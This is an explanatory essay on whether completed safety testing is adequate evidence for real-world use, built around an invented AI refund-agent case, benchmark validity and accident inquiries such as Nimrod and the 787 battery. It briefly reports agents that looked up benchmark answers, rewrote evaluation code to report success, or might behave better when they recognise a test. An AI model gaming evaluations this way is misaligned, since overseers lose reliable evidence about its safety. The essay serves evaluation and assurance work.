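# Completed safety work and adequate evidence: do test conditions represent real use?

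## What assurance, evidence and operational use mean

Safety assurance is the work of justifying confidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in aviation, rail, nuclear power and medicine have long practised it, and developers of artificial intelligence have begun to borrow their methods. Much of the work is testing. A team runs the system on a set of test cases, records how it behaves, and gives the results to an assurer, who must judge whether they justify putting the system into service. The assurer may be an internal reviewer, an outside evaluator, an auditor or a regulator.

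An assurer wants to know how a system will behave with its real users, tools and duties over months of service, but a test shows only how it behaved in selected cases under arranged conditions. A company can plan, run, sign off and report a test properly and still know little about how the system will behave in use. Whether completed safety work amounts to adequate evidence therefore depends a great deal on how well the test conditions represent real use.

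### Language models, agents and their tests

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict the next fragment of text. It answers questions, writes code or holds a conversation by repeatedly making these predictions. Nobody writes down in advance everything it will do. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover a model's capabilities after training it, and that its behaviour shifts with the wording of its instructions and the software around it. Classical safety engineering relied on components that turn the same inputs into the same outputs, so assuring a language model depends much more on tests.

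An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little human input. It usually consists of a language model inside a "scaffold". The scaffold is the set of tools, prompts and feedback loops that let the model search a database, edit a file or make a payment. A safety evaluation tests whether a model or agent does harmful things, or could do them if someone asked. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Developers publish results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, its risks and the tests it went through. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, writes that its safety and capability evaluations have long informed its decisions to release models.

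In an invented case, a company wants an AI agent to handle customer refunds. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the company's refund policy, and pays or declines. A team tests the agent before launch. The test report is marked "pass" and records 10,000 cases with no unauthorised refund, meaning no payment that the policy forbids. Only 100 of those cases, or 1%, were long conversations in which the agent had to use several tools, but such conversations will make up 10% of real use.

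### Claims, evidence and records

A claim is a statement that somebody offers evidence for, and it includes the use and conditions to which it applies. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, strictly defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about the limits within which a property will stay, for how long, under what conditions and with how much uncertainty. "The refund agent is safe" barely meets this definition. A better claim would be that during its first year, with the company's ordinary customers and a listed set of permissions, the agent will make unauthorised refunds no more often than the company can tolerate. The company would still have to specify that rate as a number.

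People who call a test report "evidence" tend not to say what it is evidence of. McCardel, Holloway and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance*, a NASA technical memorandum, argue that nothing is evidence by itself. A rock lying beyond a broken window may be evidence that a rock broke the window, or that a rock scratched the floor, but it no longer supports the first claim for anyone who believes the rock was already there. In their aviation example, an aircraft maker cites the fact that it conducted a hazard assessment as evidence that it has identified and adequately described the hazards of a new aircraft. That fact supports the conclusion only if suitable people did the assessment, the specifications they used were accurate, and crews will react to trouble as the assessors assumed. If the designers later change the aircraft, the fact that the assessment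 took place may no longer support the conclusion, even though it is still true.

McCardel and colleagues recommend writing such appeals out in full. The writer states the fact offered as evidence and the conclusion, then works out what a well-informed opponent must believe to accept the fact but reject the conclusion. The writer adds the denials of those beliefs to the argument as premises and qualifies the conclusion with a word such as "likely".

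For the refund agent, the fact is that graders found no unauthorised refund in 10,000 cases, and the conclusion is that such refunds will be rare in service. The opponent can object that the graders may have missed some, that the company may since have moved to a newer version of the model, that real customers may argue harder than the test customers did, or that the agent may have recognised the test and behaved better because of it. The company needs to rule out each of these possibilities, and the large number of cases does not help it do so. McCardel and colleagues also advise readers to doubt any precise figure for the strength of evidence. That seems right for an argument as a whole, since nobody can list every premise, but statisticians can still quantify parts of it, such as sampling error.

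An activity record is a document, such as a plan, checklist, sign-off, certificate or test report, showing that somebody did some work. Part of the trouble is that the word "record" covers both the work and its results. NIST's *Record*, an entry in a lexicon on the US standards agency's website, uses the definition from an international standard on quality management, which says a record may contain "statements of results achieved, or evidence of activities performed". (The wording dates from 2015, and ISO's *Quality management* (2026) has since replaced that edition.) A test report usually contains both. The signature on its last page is evidence that someone carried out and approved an activity. The table of outcomes is adequate evidence about the system if the results are relevant to the claim, reliable, and strong enough to support it for the intended use.

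A safety case is the document, or set of documents, in which engineers bring together the argument and evidence for a system's safety. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance for defence projects, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), defines it as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Engineers therefore need to re-examine the argument if the application or environment changes. The guidance distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report, which summarises the arguments and evidence and documents progress. This distinction matters because a reader can approve the summary without testing the underlying argument. A safety case can also become just a record of completed work. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists among the known problems that engineers tend to write safety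 cases after the fact and to look for confirmation.

### Three questions behind one "pass"

An assurer who reads "pass" has at least three questions to ask: whether the team did the work, whether they did it properly, and whether the result supports this claim, for this use. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next, and the last is the one the public, the customer and the regulator care about.

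Safety work can be completed properly without providing adequate evidence for a particular use. McCardel and colleagues imagine a pilot who holds a valid licence, a current medical certificate and the right rating for her aircraft. Examiners and doctors did the required work, and nothing suggests they did it badly. She may still be unfit to fly today because she took antihistamines for a cold or slept badly.

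Completed work still has some value as evidence. McCardel and colleagues note that aviation software built to DO-178C, the industry's standard for such software, has an excellent safety record, although engineers sometimes find defects in it. When a standard has a record like that, proof that a team followed it is a fair reason to expect good software. Proof that a company followed its own new procedure for testing refund agents doesn't justify the same confidence, because the procedure has no such record.

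SCSC's working group makes a similar distinction within the safety case. It wants one argument about the system's risk, another about why anyone should have confidence in the risk argument, and a separate conformance argument showing that the developers met the requirements of a standard. The conformance argument should make no direct claim that the developers have reduced risk enough. The group wants the three kept apart because mixing them makes the documents long and rambling, and reviewers miss the weak points.

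### Realistic cases and representative sets

Operational use means the real conditions in which a system runs: its tasks, users, tools and permissions, the safeguards around it and how long it runs. An operational profile lists the kinds of case that arise in use and how often each occurs. For the refund agent, one line of the profile would list long conversations with several tools as 10% of cases.

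Tests can match operational use in two ways that are easily confused. Realism is how closely a single test situation resembles a real one, including to the system under test. Representativeness is how closely the whole set of cases and conditions matches operational use. A driving examiner who takes learners out in ordinary traffic gives them a realistic test, but if every test takes place on a dry Sunday morning, the tests are a poor sample of a year's driving. Conversely, a test set could match the proportions of the operational profile exactly and still be unrealistic, with stilted customers whose order numbers are all 12345.

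Sierra built τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent talks with a simulated airline customer, looks things up in a database and must follow a written policy. In some tasks, the customer keeps pressing for an exception to the policy. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, looked at 13 such tasks and counted how often each agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had roughly equal overall scores, yet GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Pushy customers are realistic, but if they are more common in service than in the benchmark, as Kirgis and colleagues expect, the overall score overstates how well an agent that gives in to them would perform. Kirgis and colleagues do not measure how often real customers push, and 13 tasks is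 a small number, so the finding is better read as a warning that the benchmark's mix of customers may not match real use than as an estimate of how much this distorts the score.

### Internal, external and construct validity

Researchers who study measurement distinguish between kinds of validity, and a result that lacks one of them can fail to support a claim. Internal validity means that the result is right for the test, because the cases worked as intended and the graders scored them correctly. External validity means that the result also holds in real use. Construct validity means that the test measures the property it is named after.

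τ-Bench Airline had trouble with internal validity as well. Kirgis and colleagues went through the agents' logs, the step-by-step records of what each agent saw and did, and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys at odds with the policy that the agent had to follow, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed on all of five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 agents. Some of that rise is mere arithmetic, since the researchers began their search with tasks that almost every agent failed, and dropping such tasks will lift any average. They did check each task by hand, though, and what they found was that many of the failures belonged to the test. Faults can also push a score the other way. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that found benchmark answers online, and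 others that rewrote the evaluation code so that it reported success.

The line between internal and external validity depends on the claim. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of an agent that reaches its compute limit before it can finish a cyberattack task. The limit undermines internal validity if the testers want to measure what the agent can do in general. If they only want to know what it can do under that limit, the measurement is sound, and the remaining question is external validity, or whether the result applies elsewhere. Usage also varies between fields. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a guide to experiments that compare people with and without AI assistance, uses "internal validity" to mean whether access to AI caused the difference between them.

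Construct validity is the hardest of these to pin down. The construct is the attribute that testers want a score to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that the issue arises whenever someone reads a test as a measure of a quality that nobody can measure directly. Safety is such a quality, unlike length. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines whether a tendency to decline harmful requests exists as a single trait, and whether that trait alone determines the responses that the benchmark HarmBench adds up into a score. Unless there is reason to believe both, the score supports no claim about the model. A survey of safety benchmarks, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), describes a chain of stand-ins, in which test designers turn an abstract idea of safety into scenarios or prompts and then reduce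 the model's replies to a number. It also reports that 68% of the benchmarks it covers use isolated exchanges of one message and one reply, which don't resemble the long conversations in which people use these systems.

Repeating a test does not show whether its conditions represent real use. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that a benchmark can produce the same score every time while covering too little of what it is meant to measure.

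"Unauthorised refund" seems a better construct than "safety" because a company with a clear policy can define and count it, but a lot still depends on the definition. Kirgis and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. If the refund company's graders checked only whether the customer was entitled to a refund, and not how much the agent paid, they would miss that kind of mistake. An agent that refused every request would also get a perfect score, because it would never make an unauthorised refund.

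### What the refund report establishes

If the report records the results accurately, it shows that one version of the agent, under the test conditions, handled 10,000 cases without making a refund that the graders classed as unauthorised. This is useful evidence, because an agent that paid anyone who asked would have been very unlikely to produce that result, assuming that a fair number of the test customers asked for refunds that the policy did not allow.

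There is much less evidence about long conversations that use several tools. They made up one in a hundred test cases but will make up one in ten real cases, and the overall figure could mask a weakness that occurs only in them. The report also doesn't establish whether the team tested the version customers will use, with the same permissions and safeguards, or whether the test customers were as confused, persistent or dishonest as some real ones will be. A count of unauthorised refunds also doesn't cover other kinds of harm, such as refusing refunds to people who are owed them.

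The company could keep the report but narrow its claim. McCardel and colleagues say that people who write out their premises commonly end up weakening the conclusion. A more defensible claim for the refund agent might cover only short conversations of the kinds the team tested, with human staff handling long ones until someone has tested the agent on many more of them.

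## How records of completed work come to stand in for evidence

The person who decides whether to launch the refund agent may never open the test report. She is more likely to see one line of it on a slide, or a launch checklist with the safety testing box ticked. People shorten results as they pass them on because nobody senior has time to read 10,000 conversations. Much of this shortening is harmless, but the details they cut first are often the ones she needs to judge how far to trust the result.

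### From the test bench to the signature

The raw result of the refund agent's test is a set of logs containing every message, database query and payment, along with the model version and the agent's permissions. Suppose the team actually ran 10,300 conversations, dropped 300 that crashed, and decided in the agent's favour on 40 payments that the graders disagreed about. These numbers, like the rest of the case, are invented. The testers write a report with "pass" on the first page and put the crashes and disagreements in an appendix.

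A manager then summarises the report in one sentence for the launch meeting, "There were no unauthorised refunds in 10,000 cases." This leaves out the appendix, the model version and the fact that only 100 of the cases were long conversations with several tools. On the checklist, the sentence becomes "safety testing: complete", which omits even the result, since a test that the agent failed would also be complete. Finally, a director signs. Her signature could mean that the checklist fairly reflects what she knows, that the paperwork meets company policy, or that she accepts the risk of launching. Someone reading the file a year later may not be able to tell which.

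"Done" still gets passed along because it is short and true, and because people who know nothing about refunds or language models can check it. It also means the same thing on every project, so a manager can count the completed items across forty launches. "Passed, but we ran few long conversations and used last month's model" is much harder to pass along. A reader has to understand the agent to see why the exceptions matter, and if they do, somebody has more work to do.

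NASA's managers similarly lost sight of their engineers' doubts. When the space shuttle Columbia took off in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes how engineers estimated the damage with a modelling tool called Crater, which nobody had validated for this kind of impact. Crater predicted dangerous damage, but the engineers believed it tended to overestimate, so they judged the damage acceptable, though without much confidence. They had asked for images of the wing, but nobody passed the request on. Much of their uncertainty was lost before the analysis reached the mission managers, who heard that the foam posed no threat to the flight and spent little time on the assumptions. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

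Later records also omitted what earlier analysis had excluded. Before an earlier flight, an analysis for NASA estimated a 99% probability that no foam would come off the same area of the tank. It left out several flights with known losses and counted flights with no record of foam loss as flights with no loss. Investigators later estimated the chance of a loss at about 10%. The review before Columbia's last flight relied partly on the review that had used this calculation. That earlier review relied on a hazard report that seems to have been a single line in a log. A reader of the final record would have had to go back two documents to discover how little analysis supported it.

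Sometimes a completed risk assessment omits a hazard that officials had been told about. In 2009 the Australian government began paying for home insulation, and industry representatives told officials about deaths in New Zealand involving reflective foil. The officials reduced those discussions to short items about training, and their finished risk register left out training, competence and workplace safety. Four people died while working on the programme, two of them by electrocution after installers had used metal staples with the foil. Rae and Alexander call the risk assessment a case of "retrograde probative amnesia", because the officials knew less about the danger after it than before.

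### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander call the general problem probative blindness. A safety activity is probatively blind if it gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". They apply the term to particular activities, carried out by particular people at a particular time, so the same technique can be informative when one team uses it and probatively blind when another does.

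Safety work can play three roles. "Ensurance" makes a system safer, for instance by adding a backup. Assessment finds out how safe the system is, and assurance demonstrates its safety to other people. One activity often has to serve as both assessment and assurance. A battery maker may run a test to find out whether the battery is safe, but will also use it to convince a customer. Regulators typically assume that an activity that can demonstrate safety would have revealed danger just as readily. Probative blindness occurs when that assumption is false.

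Rae and Alexander looked for instances in accident records by searching for a specific activity that somebody intended or believed to provide new information about safety, but that did not change the organisation's beliefs. The activity also had to be linked to a cause of the accident. These conditions exclude tests that nobody ran and warnings that people understood but failed to act on. They also exclude activities that nobody expects to reveal a fault, such as poster campaigns, and safety work unrelated to the accident.

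A clear example is the battery of the Boeing 787 airliner. In November 2006 its manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through one cell to cause a short circuit. From this single documented test, the company concluded that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the others or start a fire. But it had tested a development unit instead of the final design, had not heated the battery to its maximum operating temperature, and had not fully reproduced the installation on the aircraft. Thales, which designed that part of the power system, used GS Yuasa's figures in its own analysis. Boeing used Thales's analysis, and the US aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's.

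The resulting safety assessment put the likelihood of a cell venting smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours. Two 787s suffered battery failures in January 2013, within the first 52,000 flight hours. Two events are too few for a precise rate, but the estimate was evidently far too low. Each review made the conclusion look better supported, but none of the reviewers found the weak assumption behind it.

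GS Yuasa also scanned every finished battery for stray debris and wrinkles inside the cells, and rejected fewer than 1%. Investigators later found that the scanner's resolution settings were too coarse to show either defect. A battery with either defect was therefore about as likely to pass as one without, so scanning more batteries could not have helped.

Whether beliefs changed is a flawed test of blindness, because a good safety test may find that a safe system is safe, as everyone expected. Nobody's beliefs change much in that case, but nothing has gone wrong. Rae and Alexander chose this criterion because people can usually judge whether a belief about safety was correct only in hindsight. That is a fair reason, but it seems better to ask whether the activity would have changed anyone's mind if the danger had been there.

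A completed test can also stand in for evidence when it reveals a problem that people then explain away. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, the crew tested a cement barrier by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. The pressure rose again, which should have counted as a failure. The crew expected a pass and attributed the rise to a "bladder effect". They then ran a revised test using a different pipe and accepted that result, although the drill pipe was still at high pressure.

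Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that produce probative blindness. One is a strong prior belief in safety. GS Yuasa had more than 14,000 similar cells in service, none of which had overheated in this way, so it had some reason for confidence. Another is a change of purpose, in which people who set out to learn about a danger end up trying to satisfy a standard. The organisation may also regard finding no problems as success, or its managers may badly want certainty and closure. The people doing the work may lack the necessary skills or information, or be too remote from those who design and operate the system. Lastly, it may be too late or too expensive to fix anything they find. For example, if a fault would delay a launch by six months, a tester has an incentive to blame the test.

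They offer these causes as cautious hypotheses, which is appropriate because they chose four well-documented failures and did not compare them with projects that turned out well. They also say the seven conditions prevail in many, perhaps most, organisations working with safety-critical systems. If so, finding them in a company gives an assurer reason to look harder at its evidence, but does little to distinguish companies heading for an accident from the rest.

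### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot duct in the fuselage. The design flaws that led to the accident dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

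Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft, to identify, assess and reduce potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. The Nimrod's safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, was a good opportunity to find such hazards. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the outcome "a lamentable job from start to finish".

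BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". A hazard could be both, as H73 (the fire risk from the hot duct) was, so the two figures can't be added together. For many of these hazards, BAE's reports gave only a vague recommendation for further work. The inquiry found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the misleading impression that it had finished the task properly, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The ministry's team failed to read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team then assessed the outstanding risks itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

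In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. He also said that the ministry had "entirely outsourced" the safety case to the manufacturers. His own review assigns the third phase to the ministry's team, so even a summary by someone who knows the case well can lose detail.

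The safety case was also wrong about how the aircraft behaved in service. It put the likelihood of a fuel coupling leak at once in a million flying hours, according to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the UK set up after the review. The review had counted 30 such leaks a year in 1988 and about one a fortnight by 2006. Maintenance crews could have pointed this out, but nobody had involved them. Very few people at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, knew that the safety case existed, and people could access it in full only from one computer terminal at a BAE site.

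Haddon-Cave's inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who held that belief wrote the documents meant to demonstrate it, so treating the documents as independent support would have counted the same belief twice. The inquiry concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill, care and attention would have exposed the fire risks and prevented the loss of XV230. Claims about what would have happened are usually weak, but this one is better supported than most because H73 was already on the list. Someone only had to read the list, see that the work on H73 was unfinished, and insist on finishing it.

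Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted the ministry to write shorter ones itself, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted them called "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. The government accepted 80 of his review's 84 recommendations, according to the Military Aviation Authority (2014), but rejected the new name. Rae and Alexander think renaming a common practice would have caused confusion, though they agree with him that the purpose of a safety activity affects what it can reveal.

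### What audits and certificates attest

An audit may miss the flaws in a safety case like the Nimrod's because, as Haddon-Cave complains, auditors tend to examine the process rather than the substance. At Lord Cullen's earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector testified that audits tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. He thought auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate, partly because they lacked the skill and partly because they believed their job was only to check compliance with it.

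Organisations that expect audits produce a lot of documents in a standard format, partly because these are much easier to audit than judgement or skill. In the first phase of the Australian insulation programme, inspectors visited fewer than 1% of installations. The auditors were looking for fraud and gave priority to paperwork, which an installer could have filled in honestly while still leaving a roof dangerous.

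Ben Hutchinson, a safety researcher, has studied this problem in audits with Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae. Bateman, writing on the online forum of the New Zealand magazine *Safeguard*, summarises the finding that health and safety audits were not effective at detecting the weak signals that warn of disaster, and served more to provide comfort than to find serious problems. This fits the Nimrod and insulation cases, but Bateman's one-sentence summary gives no sample or method, so it cannot establish how common the problem is.

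Certificates for AI management have similar limits. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to govern its work with AI. A certificate means that an outside body audited the management system, within a stated scope, and found that it met the standard. If the refund company held one, a customer could reasonably infer that somebody there is responsible for AI risks and that the company has a procedure for assessing them. The certificate would not show that the company assessed the refund agent correctly, or that the agent rarely makes unauthorised refunds. An auditor can grant it without running the agent on any long conversations.

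### AI developers' safety frameworks

Leading AI companies have also published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

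The frameworks were especially weak on independent checking. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Many of the commitments would be hard to check because most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. A company can keep a promise to consider a pause by considering it only briefly. Such vague wording matters in California, where a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although the law leaves it unclear what counts as a violation.

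To produce these percentages, Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present in the document, not how good it was. They acknowledge that companies may not do what their documents describe. A company may also have an excellent internal audit team that its framework never mentions. Scoring required judgement, and critics can fairly ask whether a new industry should meet standards that older ones took decades to develop. The review shows how little an outsider can verify from the frameworks, but it does not measure how safe the companies' models are.

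The reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative, has a similar limitation, because developers answer a questionnaire about their own practices. A developer might report that it pays outside experts to attack its models to find weaknesses. Readers would learn that this testing happens, but they would also need to know what the experts found, what the developer fixed, and whether the attacks failed when the experts repeated them.

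### Process evidence and product evidence

Process evidence, which concerns how people built and checked a system, still has value. Product evidence comes from observing the system itself, as in a test or a record of failures in service. Some engineers rely heavily on process evidence, and they have good reasons.

Some failures are too rare to test for. Ten billion flight hours is more than a million years of continuous flying, so nobody could have confirmed the 787 battery figure by running batteries and waiting for failures. Confidence at that level has to come largely from analysis, design rules and careful review. A disciplined process can also remove faults that no practical set of tests would find, such as an error that appears only when two unusual events coincide. Even work meant to demonstrate safety can improve it. Rae and Alexander point out that an engineer who tries to prove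 formally that a design meets its requirements may find a bug in the design or an ambiguity in the requirements. McCardel and colleagues cite the excellent safety record of aviation software built to DO-178C, which also supports this view.

The link between a good process and a safe product is itself a claim that needs support. Anyone making it must show that teams that follow the process tend to build safer products, and that the new product is similar enough for the pattern to hold. The aviation record is some evidence for the first point, but it does not separate the effect of the standard from the effects of experienced engineers, backup systems and trained pilots. Rae and Alexander found very limited evidence that safety analysis techniques in general are effective, and the results they did find varied greatly with who performed the analysis. The 787 battery's demanding certification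 process made errors in the analysis harder to challenge, because anyone who questioned the analysis also had to question a plan that every party had already approved.

The reply is even stronger for AI agents. Aviation engineers can trace a line of code to the requirement it serves and review it before the aircraft flies. Nobody wrote the refund agent's behaviour line by line, so a careful review of its software would leave much of that behaviour unexamined. AI procedures also lack a service record like that of DO-178C. If they acquire one, certificates and frameworks will be stronger evidence than they are now.

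Process evidence is most useful for establishing what a test result refers to. The refund company needs records showing which model version the team tested, who graded the payments, why 300 conversations were missing, and whether anyone changed the agent's permissions before launch. Without these records, an assurer could not tell whether the 10,000 results came from the agent that customers will use.

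## When a passed test counts as evidence of safety

A passed test is good evidence of safety only if an unsafe system would probably have failed it. GS Yuasa's battery scanner, which could not show the defects it was meant to find, is an extreme example of a test that does not meet this condition. How strong the evidence is depends on the test's discriminating power, which varies greatly between tests and measures how much more likely a safe system is to pass than an unsafe one.

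### Working out what a pass is worth

Suppose an assurer thinks, before any testing, that there is a 10% chance the refund agent is unsafe, meaning that it would make unauthorised refunds more often than the company can tolerate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, gives the chance that the agent is unsafe once it has passed:

P(unsafe | pass) = P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe) ÷ [P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe) + P(pass | safe) × P(safe)]

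P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The part before the division sign is the chance that an agent is unsafe and passes. The part in square brackets is the chance that an agent passes, safe or not.

Say that 95% of safe agents pass, and the rest fail through bad luck or grading mistakes. If 90% of unsafe agents also pass, the formula gives 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.855), or 9.5%. The assurer started at 10%, so she has learned almost nothing. If only 10% of unsafe agents pass, it gives 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.855), or 1.2%. The same sums are easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary agents, of which 100 are unsafe:

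| | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe agents that pass, out of 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Safe agents that pass, out of 900 | 855 | 855 |
| Unsafe share of the agents that pass | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| Unsafe share of the agents that fail | 18% | 67% |

Safe agents do equally well on a weak test and a strong one, so a team that tries its test only on agents it already trusts will see no difference between the two. To tell them apart, the team also has to try the test on unsafe agents.

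McCardel and colleagues mention, without endorsing it, a Bayesian definition on which a fact is evidence for a claim if it makes the claim any more probable. By that definition, even the weak test provides evidence of safety, since a pass raises the probability of safety from 90% to 90.5%. An assurer should therefore ask how much a pass raises that probability.

Running the weak test again does not help much. It would take 42 passes on the weak test to match one pass on the strong test, and that assumes the passes are independent. They won't be if the agent has the same fault every time and the test has the same gap.

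The 10% starting figure is harder to defend than the arithmetic. Someone who started at 50% would come down to 9.5% after a pass on the strong test, the same figure the first assurer reached after a pass on the weak test, starting from 10%. A new kind of system may have no track record to help choose between 10% and 50%.

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo, a critic of Bayesian statistics, has a standard that needs no starting probability. She says a claim passes a severe test if the results agree with it and the test would very probably have produced results that agreed less well had the claim been false. If a test had little chance of exposing a flaw, she does not count the pass as evidence at all. A Bayesian would credit such a test with half a point, but would give an assurer much the same advice as Mayo.

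A test's severity depends on the claim being tested. The refund company's test was much less severe for claims about long conversations with several tools than for claims about short ones. An agent that made an unauthorised refund in 1% of such long conversations would still have a 37% chance of making none in the 100 that the test included.

### "Sufficient appropriate" evidence in auditing

For decades, financial auditors have had to decide when they have checked enough. They give an opinion on whether a company's accounts contain a material misstatement, an error or fraud large enough to matter to readers. International Standard on Auditing 500 (ISA 500) requires them to obtain "sufficient appropriate audit evidence" first. "Appropriate" refers to the quality of the evidence, and the FRC, Britain's accounting regulator, defines this in its text of the standard as relevance and reliability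 in supporting the auditor's conclusions. "Sufficient" refers to the quantity. IAASA's *ISA 500* (2023), the Irish regulator's version, adds that the quantity needed depends on the risk of misstatement and the quality of the evidence.

By this standard, the refund company's report looks strong on sufficiency and weaker on appropriateness. But neither definition covers how likely a procedure was to expose a misstatement, so an auditor could satisfy the wording of both without considering it.

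In August 2026, the board that writes the international auditing standards proposed more emphasis on the purpose of each audit procedure and stronger requirements for judging relevance and reliability (IAASB, 2026). *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from Australia's standards board, the AUASB, summarises the changes. Auditors would have to evaluate relevance and reliability, which they currently need only consider. Information would become audit evidence only once an auditor had applied procedures to it, so a document merely kept on file would not qualify. The draft lists five attributes of reliable information (accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility) but describes the list as "not a checklist". Under a proposed companion standard, auditors would have to avoid favouring evidence that agrees with what they expect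 or leaving out evidence that contradicts it.

Auditors sometimes check a figure by estimating what it should be, such as a hotel's income based on its rooms, occupancy and prices. An estimate that could be out by half would match almost any set of accounts, so agreement would be weak evidence that they are correct. Under the proposed revision of ISA 520, when auditors rely on such a comparison to detect misstatements, the estimate would have to be precise enough to reveal one. They would also have to set a limit on the acceptable difference between the estimate and the recorded figure, based on the size of error that matters.

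Another proposal would relax the rules by letting auditors rely solely on tests of the company's internal controls where the risk is lower and the controls reduce it enough. At present, auditors must examine the figures directly for every material type of transaction, however low the risk. The change would give process evidence a larger role. These proposals are still under consultation, with comments due by 15 December 2026. IAASB aims to issue final standards in the last quarter of 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026).

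### Benchmarks that measure something else

A test is worse at telling safe systems from unsafe ones when it measures something other than the property it is named for, because an unsafe system may do well on what it does measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well builders of language-model benchmarks guard against this. They narrowed 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and 29 experts answered a common set of questions about those papers.

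About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Definitions were often contested in benchmarks for alignment, which is roughly whether a model behaves as its developers intend, because people disagree about what terms like "harmlessness" cover. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Just 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing results, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

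Bean and colleagues give an example from mathematics. The AIME is an exam taken without calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model that makes mistakes with large numbers could still do well on AIME questions, and its score would not show this weakness. Unrelated demands can also lower a score. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, which some models find difficult. Formatting errors make a capable model look worse than it is in a test of mathematical ability, but in a test of dangerous knowledge they could make a dangerous model look safe.

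These figures describe how researchers wrote up benchmarks, mostly in the years up to 2024, and only 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment. A paper that gives no evidence of validity may still contain a valid test. When two reviewers judged the same paper, their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The study is good evidence that benchmark builders often fail to show validity, but an assurer can't use it to judge a particular company's safety test.

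One way to check is to compare scores across tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows two criteria from psychology. Tests of the same ability should give broadly similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should give different results (discriminant validity). The refund company could write a second test of unauthorised refunds with different customers and see whether both tests rank several agents in the same order. If both rankings only reflected how often each agent refused requests of any kind, the tests would be measuring refusal.

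### Tests that do not draw out what a model can do

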